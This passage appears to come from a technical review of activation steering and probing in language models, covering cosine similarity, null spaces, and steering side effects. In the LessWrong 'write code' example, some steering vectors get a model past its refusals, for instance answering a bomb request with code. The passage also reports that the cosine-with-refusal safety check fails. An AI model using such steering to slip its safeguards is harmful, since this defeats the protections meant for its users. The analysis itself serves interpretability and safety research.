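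The refusal direction had a cosine of −0.06 with the detection direction built from activations by difference in means, and 0.12 with the one built from tokens. The 0.12 is mostly due to the overlapping token lists. The two detection directions had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, although each separated the questions almost perfectly. With 100 examples and 2,304 entries per activation, many very different directions can be good detectors.

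Adding the difference-in-means direction, which points from real things to invented ones, made the model refuse less often and make up more answers, the opposite of what one might expect. The direction came from a contrast between questions, so it includes every systematic difference in how the model represents the two sets, but nothing that distinguishes a refusal from a made-up answer. Finding a direction for refusing would require comparing activations before refusals with activations before made-up answers.

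Steering with the detection direction built from tokens changed the model's behaviour, even though that direction is almost perpendicular to the refusal direction. At a strength of 15 in layers 20 to 25, it lowered the share of made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%, and the model did not refuse any of 50 questions about real things. Galeone and colleagues then rotated the detection direction towards the refusal direction. On 20 questions about invented things, the model refused 60% without steering, 85% with the unrotated detection direction, 90% after a rotation of 15 degrees and 80% after one of 90 degrees. The steered results differ by at most two questions, so they don't favour any angle.

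They chose a rotation of 15 degrees and tested it on new questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones. The model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things. The rotated vector clearly works, but it was compared only with no steering, so the test does not establish that it works better than the unrotated detection direction.

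Comparisons between models give a further reason not to infer controllability or behaviour from the cosine. Llama 3.2 1B refused all the questions about invented things, although the cosine between its detection and refusal directions was 0.20, close to the values in models that make up most of their answers. In Gemma 2 2B, the cosine was 0.1197 before instruction tuning and 0.1200 after it, because both vectors come from the unembedding weights, which tuning hardly changed. The activations changed in a way that a cosine between fixed weight vectors cannot measure. Before tuning, real things scored higher on the detection direction than invented ones, and after tuning they scored lower.

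### One vector in both roles

If a researcher uses the same vector to detect a behaviour and to control it, the detection and control directions have a cosine similarity of 1 by construction. The researcher can then test whether good detection leads to control, without a difference in direction affecting the result.

In Galeone's second task, the same direction both detected the behaviour and controlled it. When asked for JSON, a data format, Gemma 2 2B always wrapped its output in code-fence marks. The researchers subtracted the unembedding vector of the fence from that of an opening brace. This direction distinguished prompts that would lead to a fence from those that wouldn't, and adding it removed the fence from every answer, which none of 100 random directions did. But its cosine with a difference-in-means direction, computed from activations with and without the fence, was near zero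 here too, even though the behaviour is easy to control. Galeone and colleagues therefore reject their initial idea of using the cosine to predict which behaviours can be steered.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied capitulation, a behaviour that is harder to control, in which a model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one after an objection. They asked eight models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters trivia questions and then objected to the answers. For each question on which a model capitulated to some objections and resisted others, they subtracted the mean activation before resisting from the mean before capitulating, which compares the two behaviours on the same question. They then averaged the differences over questions.

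They tested each direction as a detector on questions not used to construct it. In seven of the eight models it did better than a threshold based on shuffled labels, and in three it also reached their preset minimum for a usable direction, an AUROC of 0.70. They then ablated the direction at every layer in three of the seven models that had exceeded the shuffled-label threshold.

| Model | AUROC | Change in capitulations, in percentage points | 95% interval |
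|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Ablation reliably changed the behaviour only in Qwen2.5 7B, where it lowered the capitulation rate from 17.8% to 13.0%, a change of −4.8 percentage points. Being a statistically significant detector was therefore not enough for a direction to control the behaviour. Aamir and Bin Adil argue that the quality of the detector predicts whether ablation works, which is plausible but based on three data points. The interval for the smallest model includes −4.8, so the direction there may matter just as much as in Qwen2.5 7B. The Llama interval excludes an effect of that size, which makes Llama the stronger example of detection without control, though its detector was barely above the minimum.

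The direction may partly reflect the wording of the objections, because whenever a model gave in to one objection to its answer and resisted another, the two objections were of different types, such as an appeal to an expert and an expression of disappointment. The negative control was the ablation in Qwen2.5 1.5B, but ablating a random direction in Qwen2.5 7B would have tested the one positive result more directly.

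In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a direction that detected correct answers in Qwen2 7B also made them more frequent. They trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97 in 11 models. In Qwen2 7B, they scaled the probe's weights to length 1 and added them to the activations at one layer, multiplied by a coefficient. As the coefficient went from −5 to +5, the error rate on 617 held-out questions fell by 9.1 percentage points, from 61% to 52%. Of the two control directions, a random one raised the error rate by 0.8 points, and a random one made perpendicular to the probe changed it by 0.3.

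They repeated the test in five more models, using a direction from partial least squares, which finds directions that vary with the labels. The table gives the reduction in errors, in percentage points, for all six models.

| Model | Learned direction | Random direction | Perpendicular random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
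| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The learned direction reduced errors the most in every model, but the evidence from Gemma 2 2B is weak. Cho and colleagues report an advantage of 7.3 points there, mostly because the perpendicular direction increased errors. With 617 questions, the standard error of a difference between two error rates is about 2.8 points if the runs are independent, which is at least as large as the learned direction's own effect. The two controls, the random and perpendicular directions, are also nearly identical. Cho and colleagues describe the perpendicular direction as the random direction minus its component along the learned one, and in thousands of dimensions removing that component changes almost nothing.

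A direction can also control a property without detecting it cleanly. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) had models begin each step with a heading such as "Reasoning" or "Code". They subtracted the mean activation at a tool's heading from the mean at the reasoning heading. On mathematics problems, adding the resulting vector lowered the number of tool calls per problem in Llama 3.1 8B from 1.93 to 0.35, while removing the activations' component along it raised the number to 2.25. The cosines between this vector and activations at tool calls were widely spread and formed two clusters, although they would be expected to be consistently negative for a vector that suppresses tool calls.

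### What to compare instead

When activations vary much more along some axes than along others, a probe's weights and a steering vector are expected to have a low cosine, even if both concern the same property. A low cosine therefore does not show that the properties differ, or that the behaviour will be hard to control. It is better to convert the probe into a pattern, by multiplying its weights by the covariance of the activations, and then compare that pattern with the steering vector. In the first two-entry example, this raises the cosine with δ from 0.20 to 1. The conversion does not require inverting a matrix, so it can be done even with few examples.

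Patterns need their own null distribution, because multiplying probe weights by the covariance matrix stretches them most along the axes with the most variance. For example, if two uncorrelated axes have variances of 1 and 100, the perpendicular weight vectors (3, 1) and (−1, 3) become the patterns (3, 100) and (−1, 300), which have a cosine of 0.999. The appropriate baseline is therefore the cosine between the steering vector and the patterns of probes for unrelated properties.

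A high cosine between the probe's weights and the steering vector can also result from regularization. In Sadeghi and Becker's family of directions, increasing λ raised the cosine with δ from below 0.5 to 1 without any change to the model or the examples. A heavily regularized probe will therefore have weights close to δ whether or not the model uses the property. A high cosine is evidence that adding the steering vector will raise the probe's score. This matters to someone who uses the probe to monitor a steered model, but a higher score does not show that the model's behaviour has changed.

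Comparing two probes' scores is a better way to tell whether they detect the same thing than comparing their weights. Galeone's two detectors had a cosine of 0.11, and both worked on the same questions. Cho and colleagues found an absolute cosine of 0.08 between probes for correct answers trained on two different datasets. The probes trained on the first dataset did worse than chance on the second, although new probes trained on the second were almost perfect. Because the cosines are nearly the same, we can tell only from the scores that Galeone's detectors are interchangeable on the data in question and Cho and colleagues' probes are not.

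A comparison of how well two vectors control a property has to measure the model's behaviour. The most informative design uses both the probe and δ to score held-out examples and to steer the model, with steering strengths that cause the same change on neutral text and random directions as controls. If the probe detects better and δ steers better, as in most of Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the results don't conflict, because each vector is doing what it is suited to. If neither steers the model, the next thing to check is whether the examples contrast two behaviours or only two kinds of input.

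## When different directions produce the same behaviour

A probe and a steering vector for the same property can be nearly perpendicular because the probe is used to detect the property and the steering vector to change it. Two steering vectors that change a model's behaviour in the same way can also be nearly perpendicular, and Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that this is unavoidable. If many vectors have the same effect, we cannot tell from the behaviour which of them is "the politeness direction", and a low cosine between two candidates is not evidence against either.

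### The null-space argument

To a first approximation, adding αv to an activation changes the logits by αJv. Suppose J sends some other vector n to zero. Then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

so v + n has the same first-order effect as v. The vectors that J sends to zero form its null space. Every multiple of n is also in the null space, so infinitely many directions have the same effect as v. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore call steering vectors non-identifiable, meaning that no amount of data on inputs and outputs could single one out.

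A long enough n can make the cosine very low. In the example where the output depends only on the first entry, (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same effect but a cosine of −0.8. The vector (1, 0) also has that effect and is less than a third as long as either. In general, only one vector with a given first-order effect has the shortest length, and it has no component in the null space. So when several directions produce the same behaviour, choosing the shortest vector can single one out.

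Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the computation after the steered layer is differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts are varied enough for different degrees of a trait to produce distinguishable activations, and that J has a rank of at least 1, so that steering can affect the output at all. These assumptions do not guarantee a null space. J has about 50,000 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and about 4,000 columns, one for each entry of the activation, and a matrix of that shape can map every non-zero vector to a non-zero output. The proof therefore also requires the rank of J to be lower than its number of columns, which is a claim about trained networks that needs evidence.

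In addition, n has to be in the null space for every prompt. If J is (1, 0) for one prompt and (0, 1) for another, each has a null space, but no non-zero vector is in both. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect the null spaces of different prompts to overlap heavily, because they think all prompts affect the same few dimensions of the output. Models with LayerNorm have one direction that is null for every prompt, (1, 1, …, 1), but Llama and Qwen models don't have it because they use RMSNorm.

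Even without a null space, when every direction changes the model's output, different directions can have the same effect on a measured behaviour. Suppose a classifier gives each text a single politeness score. Steering with a small vector v changes the expected score by about g · v, where g is the gradient of the expected score. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, 4,095 independent directions are perpendicular to g, and adding a small vector along any of them to v leaves the score about the same. The score therefore cannot identify a unique steering direction. For example, two vectors can make a model equally polite even if one also makes it answer in French.

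### Testing for equivalence

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They steered each model at its middle layer with a difference-in-means vector v, then with v + v⊥, where v⊥ is a random vector perpendicular to v. They compared the classifier scores of the resulting texts using Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. Most of the differences were small, including on prompts with new topics or in new genres.

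Truthfulness and agreeableness were exceptions. For both, d was about 0.7 on prompts similar to those that produced the vectors, a fairly large difference by the usual conventions. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to variable classifier scores. But d has the standard deviation in its denominator, so more variable scores should make it smaller.

It is also unclear how much adding v⊥ changed the vector's direction. In the main test v⊥ has length 1, but the length of v is not stated. If v had length 10, the cosine between v and v + v⊥ would be 0.995, so the test would compare two nearly identical vectors. Another version of the paper describes scaling v⊥ so that the sum is about as long as v, but because the two vectors are orthogonal, this is possible only if v⊥ is much shorter than v. Whatever the length of v⊥, the sum still contains all of v. The test can therefore show that adding a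 random orthogonal vector does not stop a steering vector from working, but not that a vector with no component along v would work.

The comparison between extraction methods is better in this respect, because the difference-in-means vectors and the directions of greatest variance do differ, with cosines from −0.54 to 0.32. The texts they produced still had similar scores. Similar scores are evidence of equivalence only if each vector has a clear effect. If the average score is 0.50 without steering and 0.51 and 0.52 with two vectors, the scores are similar only because neither vector does much. If the vectors raise it to 0.90 and 0.91, they are equivalent by that measure. Each comparison therefore needs the unsteered score and the score for a random vector of the same length as baselines.

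A direction of greatest variance has no natural sign, so a method can return it pointing either way. If two vectors both seem to raise a trait but have a negative cosine, such as −0.54, the researcher should also test one of them in reverse. The reversed vector should lower the trait. If it raises the trait too, the effect comes from disturbing the model and not from the direction.

### What the logit distances show

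Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared logits, which avoids the classifiers. Here v⊥ had the same length as v, and so did a separate random vector v_rand. With ℓ(v) for the logits of the model steered with v, they calculated

R = ‖ℓ(v) − ℓ(v + v⊥)‖ / ‖ℓ(v) − ℓ(v_rand)‖

R was between 0.67 and 0.73 in Qwen and between 0.47 and 0.68 in Llama. The researchers conclude that perpendicular changes disturb the output less than random ones do.

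But equal lengths alone would make R less than 1. Let all three vectors have length s. Changing v to v + v⊥ is a step of length s. Changing v to v_rand means taking v away and adding v_rand. Since a random vector is almost perpendicular to v, this is a step of length √(s² + s²), or √2 s. If J stretched all directions equally, we would get

R = s / (√2 s) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

This calculation is not in the paper, but its result is close to all five Qwen values. The calculation doesn't require v⊥ to have any special property, and v⊥ has none, because v_rand is also almost perpendicular to v.

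A similar calculation explains the lower values in Llama. Let a be the distance that steering with v moves the logits, and b the further distance that adding v⊥ moves them. If the two changes in the logits are perpendicular and v_rand has as large an effect as v⊥, the distance between ℓ(v) and ℓ(v_rand) should be √(a² + b²). The last column of the table applies this formula to the published figures in the other columns.

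| Model and trait | Steering with v (a) | Adding v⊥ to v (b) | Distance from v to v_rand | √(a² + b²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 | 59.9 |
| Qwen, sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 86.2 | 92.2 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 | 163.6 |
| Qwen, politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 73.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen, agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 96.9 | 99.5 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 | 135.4 |
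| Llama, sentiment | 87.7 | 61.8 | 100.9 | 107.3 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 | 226.7 | 239.1 |
| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 144.3 | 153.0 |
| Llama, agreeableness | 120.0 | 85.0 | 128.0 | 147.0 |

The formula predicts the measured distance to within 7% in nine of the ten rows. R is lower in Llama because v changes the logits more than a random vector of the same length does.

The table is evidence that v and v + v⊥ are not interchangeable. Adding v⊥ moved the logits 85 to 105% as far as steering did in Qwen, and 54 to 84% as far in Llama. If v⊥ were mostly in the null space, it would hardly have moved them. The trait scores can still be similar, because a random change in the output is unlikely to push one particular trait consistently up or down. Venkatesh and Kurapath give much the same explanation in an appendix, which does not require J to have a null space.

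Their estimate of the size of the null space is also indirect. They collected activations on 200 prompts, computed the covariance matrix and counted its singular values above 0.01. This effective rank was 57 to 63 in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen, and they conclude that 86 to 94% of the activation space does not affect the output. (Their own formula gives about 98.5% for Llama and 93 to 94% for Qwen.)

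The covariance matrix describes how activations vary, whereas J describes how the output responds to them. An entry that equals 5 on every prompt has no variance, but changing it to 6 might greatly change the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the two null spaces coincide. The sample size also limits the result. Because 200 activations can vary around their mean in at most 199 independent directions, and each activation has 4,096 entries, at least 95% of the space would have seemed inert in any model.

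### Over 800 perpendicular vectors for writing code

The null-space argument concerns small changes, but perpendicular vectors can also have the same effect when they are long. Jacob G-W (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a search for such vectors in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat. It started from a vector that, added at layer 8, made the model answer in Python code. Asked how to build a bomb, for instance, the steered model defined a Python class called "Bomb". The search then had four steps:

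1. Add the original vector at layer 8 and record the activation at layer 16, averaged over the token positions.
2. Add a new vector at layer 8 instead, and adjust it by gradient descent so that the average activation at layer 16 gets closer to the recorded one.
3. After each adjustment, remove the new vector's components along the original vector and along all the vectors found so far.
4. When the new vector is finished, start again with another.

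A space with 2,048 dimensions can hold at most 2,048 mutually perpendicular vectors. The search found 1,558 before the new vectors shrank to zero. Most of the first 800 or so made the model write code, usually Python but sometimes another language such as JavaScript. After about the 1,030th, most made it refuse or give an ordinary answer that it would normally withhold. The search used only one prompt, but the effect also carried over to others.

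The new vectors had lengths of about 20, compared with 7 for the original. When Jacob G-W shortened some of them to 7, the model refused, as it does without steering.

Readers proposed in the comments that the model has a single true direction for code, and that each vector works because it has a small component along that direction. These components would have to be very small, because the squared cosines of mutually perpendicular vectors with any fixed direction add up to at most 1. At most 11 of the vectors can have a cosine of 0.3 with the code direction, and if 800 have the same cosine, it is at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. A vector with a cosine that low has to be long to have much effect, which fits the increase in length.

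Averaging the vectors tests whether only their component along the code direction matters. The average keeps their mean component in that direction, while their other components, being perpendicular, partly cancel. If so, the average should work as well as any single vector. But the average of the first 20 vectors made the model refuse, the average of the first three made it answer the question in prose, and the average of the first two produced a mixture of code and refusals.

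The average of n perpendicular vectors of equal length is √n times shorter than each of them, so the average of 20 vectors of length 20 has a length of about 4.5. The averages produced code again when Jacob G-W multiplied them by √n. The effect therefore depends on more than the component along a single direction. The null-space argument does not explain these vectors either, because if Jv were the same for all of them, it would also be the same for their average, however short the average is. These vectors are apparently too long for the first-order formula to hold.

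Jacob G-W considers two other explanations. The model may have many separate directions for code, so that it can use one that doesn't interfere with whatever else it has to represent, though 800 seems far more than it would need. Or the search may find adversarial vectors, unnatural inputs that happen to trigger the behaviour. The vectors are very long, which supports this, but they also work on other prompts, which is some evidence against it. Another suggestion from the comments is that each vector promotes a different token typical of code, and the model then continues in code. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. They used one small model, and much of the evidence comes from reading its outputs.

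### Convergence in later layers

The layers between 8 and 16 make the vectors' effects more similar, whatever the reason so many of the vectors work. For example, if those layers multiplied the first entry of a change by 5 and left the second alone, the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) would become (5, 1) and (5, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.92.

The search selected for similar activations at layer 16, but only on one prompt. A reader of the post therefore tried the vectors on a different prompt, a question about feeding a cat. The activations at layer 16 under different code vectors were again nearly parallel, while those under random vectors had low cosines. The last few hundred vectors, which often failed to produce code, also led to less similar activations at layer 16. These cosines compare whole activations, which have a shared component even without steering, so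 the comparison with random vectors is essential. That comparison is fair only if the random vectors are as long as the code vectors.

Subtracting the unsteered activation before comparing removes that shared component. The method that produced the original code vector also found two perpendicular vectors that stopped a model from refusing. The changes they caused in a later layer had a cosine of 0.52 over all token positions and 0.87 at the marker that ends the prompt. The average over all pairs of vectors from the same run, including those with different effects, was 0.25. That average is a much better baseline than zero, because steering vectors with unrelated effects can disturb later layers in partly the same way.

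Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, followed such changes through an entire network. They used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning, one at a time and each for a single layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the layer 14 vector raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 14.3% to 40.0%, and the layer 19 vector raised it to 38.4%. But when the change caused by the layer 14 vector reached layer 19, its cosine similarity with the layer 19 vector was only 0.13.

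However, steering at different layers had similar effects at the end of the network. For any two layers before the last, the resulting changes, averaged over inputs, had a cosine of at least 0.75. Sinii and colleagues did not compare this with vectors trained for an unrelated task, so part of the similarity may not be specific to the task.

The exception was the last layer's vector, whose cosine with the others was about 0.21. It mostly made the model begin its answer with "To", and adding that word to the prompt without steering gave about 75% of the same improvement. Here the low cosine did correspond to a difference in how the vectors worked.

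Vectors from different layers are especially hard to compare directly. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, vectors for Gemma 3 12B from two question sets and from pooled data had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with one another. A vector from another question set, taken from layer 3, was not aligned with any of them but still had an effect when used on questions from one of the other sets. The cosine between vectors from two layers does not account for how the layers in between change the earlier vector. A better test is to add the earlier vector, record the change it causes at the later layer, and compare that change with the later vector.

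### What a low cosine rules out

If two methods give reliable estimates, with high split-half cosines, a low cosine between their vectors means they have not both found the same direction. It also limits how much effect both vectors can have for their length. For small changes, a vector's effect on a score is proportional to its length times its cosine with the gradient. If two vectors are perpendicular, their squared cosines with the gradient add up to at most 1, so they cannot both have more than 71% of the largest effect possible at their length. A perpendicular substitute therefore often has to be longer to have the same effect, and a researcher who reports one should also report its length.

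Two vectors with a low cosine can still produce the same behaviour, or act through the same computation in later layers. But some steering vectors may have no perpendicular substitute. Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 while keeping them perpendicular to the original ones, and neither performed as well as the original. This may be because solving mathematics problems depends on more specific changes than writing something that looks like code.

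The right layer for the comparison depends on the claim. To test whether two methods recovered the same vector, a researcher should compare the vectors where they enter the network. To test whether the vectors trigger the same later computation, the researcher should take the cosine between the changes they cause in the layers where that computation takes place, with unrelated steering vectors as the baseline. Close to the output, this cosine becomes nearly the same as the cosine of effects. A low value there shows that the outputs change differently, although a classifier that measures a single trait may still score both sets of texts the same.

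## Whether similar directions have similar side effects

Steering vectors that point in different directions can change a model's behaviour in the same way. Two studies found that the cosine between the steering vectors for two behaviours is a weak guide to whether steering one will change the other. Two others found a clearer link between cosines and behaviour.

Let v_A be the steering vector for behaviour A, and let g_B be the gradient of behaviour B's score, the direction in which that score rises fastest. For small changes,

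effect of steering A on B ≈ α g_B · v_A

This formula doesn't include v_B, the steering vector for B. The cosine between v_A and v_B is a good substitute only if v_B points in nearly the same direction as g_B, and a vector can raise B's score without pointing in nearly that direction.

The vectors v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6. If the gradients for behaviours A and B are g_A = (1, −1) and g_B = (0.5, 1), each vector raises its own behaviour, v_A by 1 and v_B by 1.1. Steering with v_A also raises behaviour B by 0.5, as the positive cosine would suggest, but steering with v_B lowers behaviour A by 0.2 (0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2). Making v_A perpendicular to v_B would not reliably prevent side effects, because v_A could still have a component along g_B. Ong and colleagues cite work by Bhandari and colleagues in which steering one personality trait still affected others after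 the researchers made the vectors perpendicular.

### Measuring the side effects of 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues tested how often cosines mislead in practice by measuring the effect of each steering vector on all 67 behaviours in their list, including empathy, thoroughness, humour, refusal strictness and writing unit tests. They built each vector as a difference in means from about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it, and added it at one middle layer of Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B or Qwen2.5 7B. They counted a vector as valid only if it changed its target behaviour in the intended direction, which left 52 vectors in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen.

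A side effect can appear only where the behaviour has a chance to occur, so the researchers used six sets of 16 prompts, including coding tasks, angry customers and borderline-harmful requests. For each vector, they found the widest range of steering strengths that still gave coherent text, then sampled four responses to every prompt at each of five strengths in that range. Each entry in the resulting matrix of effects is the slope of one behaviour's score against one vector's steering strength, averaged over the 96 prompts. This took about 128,000 responses per model.

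The judge, Gemma 4 31B, rated every response for every behaviour, usually from 1 to 4. Each score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, so a response with a 50% chance of a 2 and a 50% chance of a 3 scores 2.5. A second judge from another model family ranked a subset of the responses very similarly, with a correlation of 0.93. The check against human ratings was much weaker. One of the researchers rated responses for 15 behaviours, starting from a language model's draft ratings, and agreement with the judge reached the preset minimum for only four. The matrix is therefore good evidence of how language models rate changes in behaviour, but it is less certain that people would rate them the same way.

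Between 33% and 50% of the tested effects on other behaviours were statistically significant. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, while a random direction changed scores by about 0.007 points in a small control experiment. One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix, with some vectors making the model elaborate by adding examples and suggestions and others making it terse.

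### How much the cosine explains

Ong and colleagues then tried to predict the effects from cosines. They set aside one behaviour, fitted a straight line to the effects among all the others, and used the line to predict that behaviour's effects on the others and their effects on it. They repeated this for every behaviour and several versions of the cosine. The table gives the share of variation in the held-out effects that each version explained.

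| Cosine between steering vectors | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| Main shared component removed | 6% | 23% | 3% |
| Whitened | 21% | 23% | 16–17% |
| Mapped to a later layer (best layer tried) | 15% | 7% | 18% |

The smallest figure for the unmodified cosine exceeded every value from shuffled data, so the cosines contain some information about side effects. But which version works best depends on the model. In Qwen, the component that the steering vectors share provides most of the cosine's predictive value, whereas in Gemma 3 12B, removing it reveals a relation that it had hidden. Finding out which case applies requires measuring some side effects first. Whitening is the safest of the four versions on these figures, but it leaves more than three quarters of the variation unexplained.

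The last row is an approximate version of comparing vectors by their effects. It applies a linear map that predicts activations a few layers later to both vectors, then computes their cosine. This helped in both Gemma models but not in Qwen, and it explained well under half of the variation. The method still compares two steering vectors, but the formula requires comparing a steering vector with a gradient.

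In a smaller experiment with 26 vectors, each behaviour had its own steering layer. Predictions based on the cosine were slightly worse than always guessing the average, with a held-out score of −2%. The weak relation in the main experiment may therefore appear only when all vectors are added at the same layer, although the smaller experiment also used fewer prompts and shorter responses.

A separate analysis examined the safety check that compares a steering vector with the refusal direction. If the cosine predicted the vector's effect on refusals, cosine and effect should have a clear positive correlation across vectors. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 in the three models. With about 50 vectors per model, the 95% intervals are wide, but their upper ends are only 0.06 to 0.19, so they exclude the moderate positive correlation the check would need.

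This analysis doesn't quite test the check as people use it. They assume that a cosine near zero means a small effect in either direction, and testing that would require correlating the absolute values of the cosines and the effects. The measured effects are also averages over all six prompt sets, although refusal is a realistic option mainly for the borderline-harmful set, and none of the prompts was a serious attempt to get past the model's safeguards. The result is a good reason not to rely on the check, but it doesn't show how badly the check would fail on dangerous requests.

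### Forecasting with probes

Ong and colleagues got better predictions by treating the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. Their forecast is

predicted effect of A on B = r_B · (W v_A)

Here W is the linear map to a later layer, and r_B is the weight vector of a linear probe that predicts the judge's score for B from activations at that layer. Both come from one or two thousand ordinary, unsteered responses. The product Wᵀr_B replaces the unknown gradient g_B, so the forecast for A's effect on B can differ from that for B's effect on A.

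The substitution is imperfect because W describes which activations tend to follow one another in ordinary text, not the effect of changing an activation. If polite responses also tend to be long, W may map a politeness vector to one that partly represents length, even if adding the politeness vector doesn't make responses longer.

For a vector that the method had not seen, the researchers ranked the affected behaviours by predicted effect, from most suppressed to most amplified, and compared this with the measured ranking. They included only the 37 to 46 behaviours that probes could detect well. These are the average rank correlations:

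| Prediction | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without the map W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with the map W | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Estimated maximum, given measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

In the Gemma models, most of the improvement over the unmodified cosine comes from replacing the second steering vector with a probe. This fits the formula, since a probe for B's score is a more natural substitute for the gradient of that score than a vector designed to produce B. Across all 67 behaviours, the full method's correlations dropped to between 0.22 and 0.30.

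In its best-known result, the method predicted whether steering would amplify or suppress a behaviour. Among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it was right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome.

However, the unmodified cosine did nearly as well. Among its own top tenth of predictions, it had the right sign in 66%, 75% and 67% of cases. On effects that both methods could predict, the forecast was ahead by 1 to 4 percentage points, but the 95% interval for each model included zero. The figures of 68 to 78% are therefore not evidence that the forecast predicts signs better than a cosine. The forecast does rank a vector's effects more accurately, and it covers behaviours for which no valid steering vector exists.

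Neither method is good for finding the largest effects. When the researchers used the forecast to list the five behaviours that a new vector should affect most, 25 to 34% of those listed were among the model's largest effects. The figure was 42 to 54% when they instead listed the behaviours that other vectors had affected most on average, which required no information about the new vector.

### The asymmetry argument

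Ong and colleagues attribute the cosine's failure to predict side effects largely to its symmetry. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A symmetric measure gives both effects the same sign, so it must get one of them wrong. The two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of the pairs of behaviours where both were significant, and nearly all of these results held up when the researchers retested them.

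Even so, a symmetric measure could get most of the signs right. Each pair has two signs, and the measure can get both right when they agree and one right when they differ. Out of 100 pairs with 18 disagreements, it could get 182 of the 200 signs right, or 91%. With 26 disagreements, it could get 87%. The cosine's 66 to 75% is well below both figures. The percentages cover different sets of effects, because the cosine's top predictions include some that are too small to have a reliable sign, but the gap is too large for asymmetry to be the obvious explanation.

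The sizes of the effects lead to a similar conclusion. A symmetric measure gives one value for both effects in a pair, so it can at best predict their average. In the earlier example, the effects of 0.5 and −0.2 average 0.15, and each is 0.35 away from it. Across the matrices, these deviations made up 35 to 41% of the sum of squared effects, so an ideal symmetric measure could account for the remaining 59 to 65%. The true limit is somewhat lower because these figures include each vector's effect on its own behaviour. The best version of the cosine explained only 23%.

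The symmetry of cosine similarity therefore limits its predictions, but most of the failure must have another cause. Most likely, a behaviour's steering vector is a poor approximation to the behaviour's gradient, which would make the predictions less accurate even if every pair of effects were symmetric.

### Direction without size

*How Far Can You Steer?* covers fewer behaviours but more models and layers. It uses difference-in-means vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a preference for the model's own survival, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At each of seven depths, it steers with each behaviour's vector and measures the other six behaviours, which gives 42 combinations per depth in each model and 1,176 in total. Every vector is 20% as long as a typical activation at its layer. Each behaviour is measured by the probability that the model picks the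 answer matching it over the opposite answer, so no judge is needed.

Within each set of 42 combinations, the paper correlates the ranks of the cosines with the ranks of the effects. The average correlation over the 28 sets is 0.290, and the averages for individual models range from 0.214 to 0.372. Squaring 0.290 gives about 8%, which is in the range that the unmodified cosine explained in the larger study. The two results are therefore closer than the words "significantly predictive" and "fails" might suggest.

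The p-value of 0.000198 is a poor measure of how strong the relation is. The test reassigns the seven behaviour names to the vectors in every possible way and counts how often the correlation is at least as high as the real one. There are 7! = 5,040 assignments, including the correct one, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/5,040, or 0.000198. The correct assignment gave the highest correlation, so only adding more behaviours, rather than models or layers, could have lowered the p-value further.

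Without the signs, the paper's correlation between the size of the cosine and the size of the effect drops to 0.042. For example, suppose four cosines are 0.4, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.4, and the corresponding effects are 1, 3, −3 and −1. All the signs match, and the rank correlation is 0.6. Without the signs, the larger cosines go with the smaller effects.

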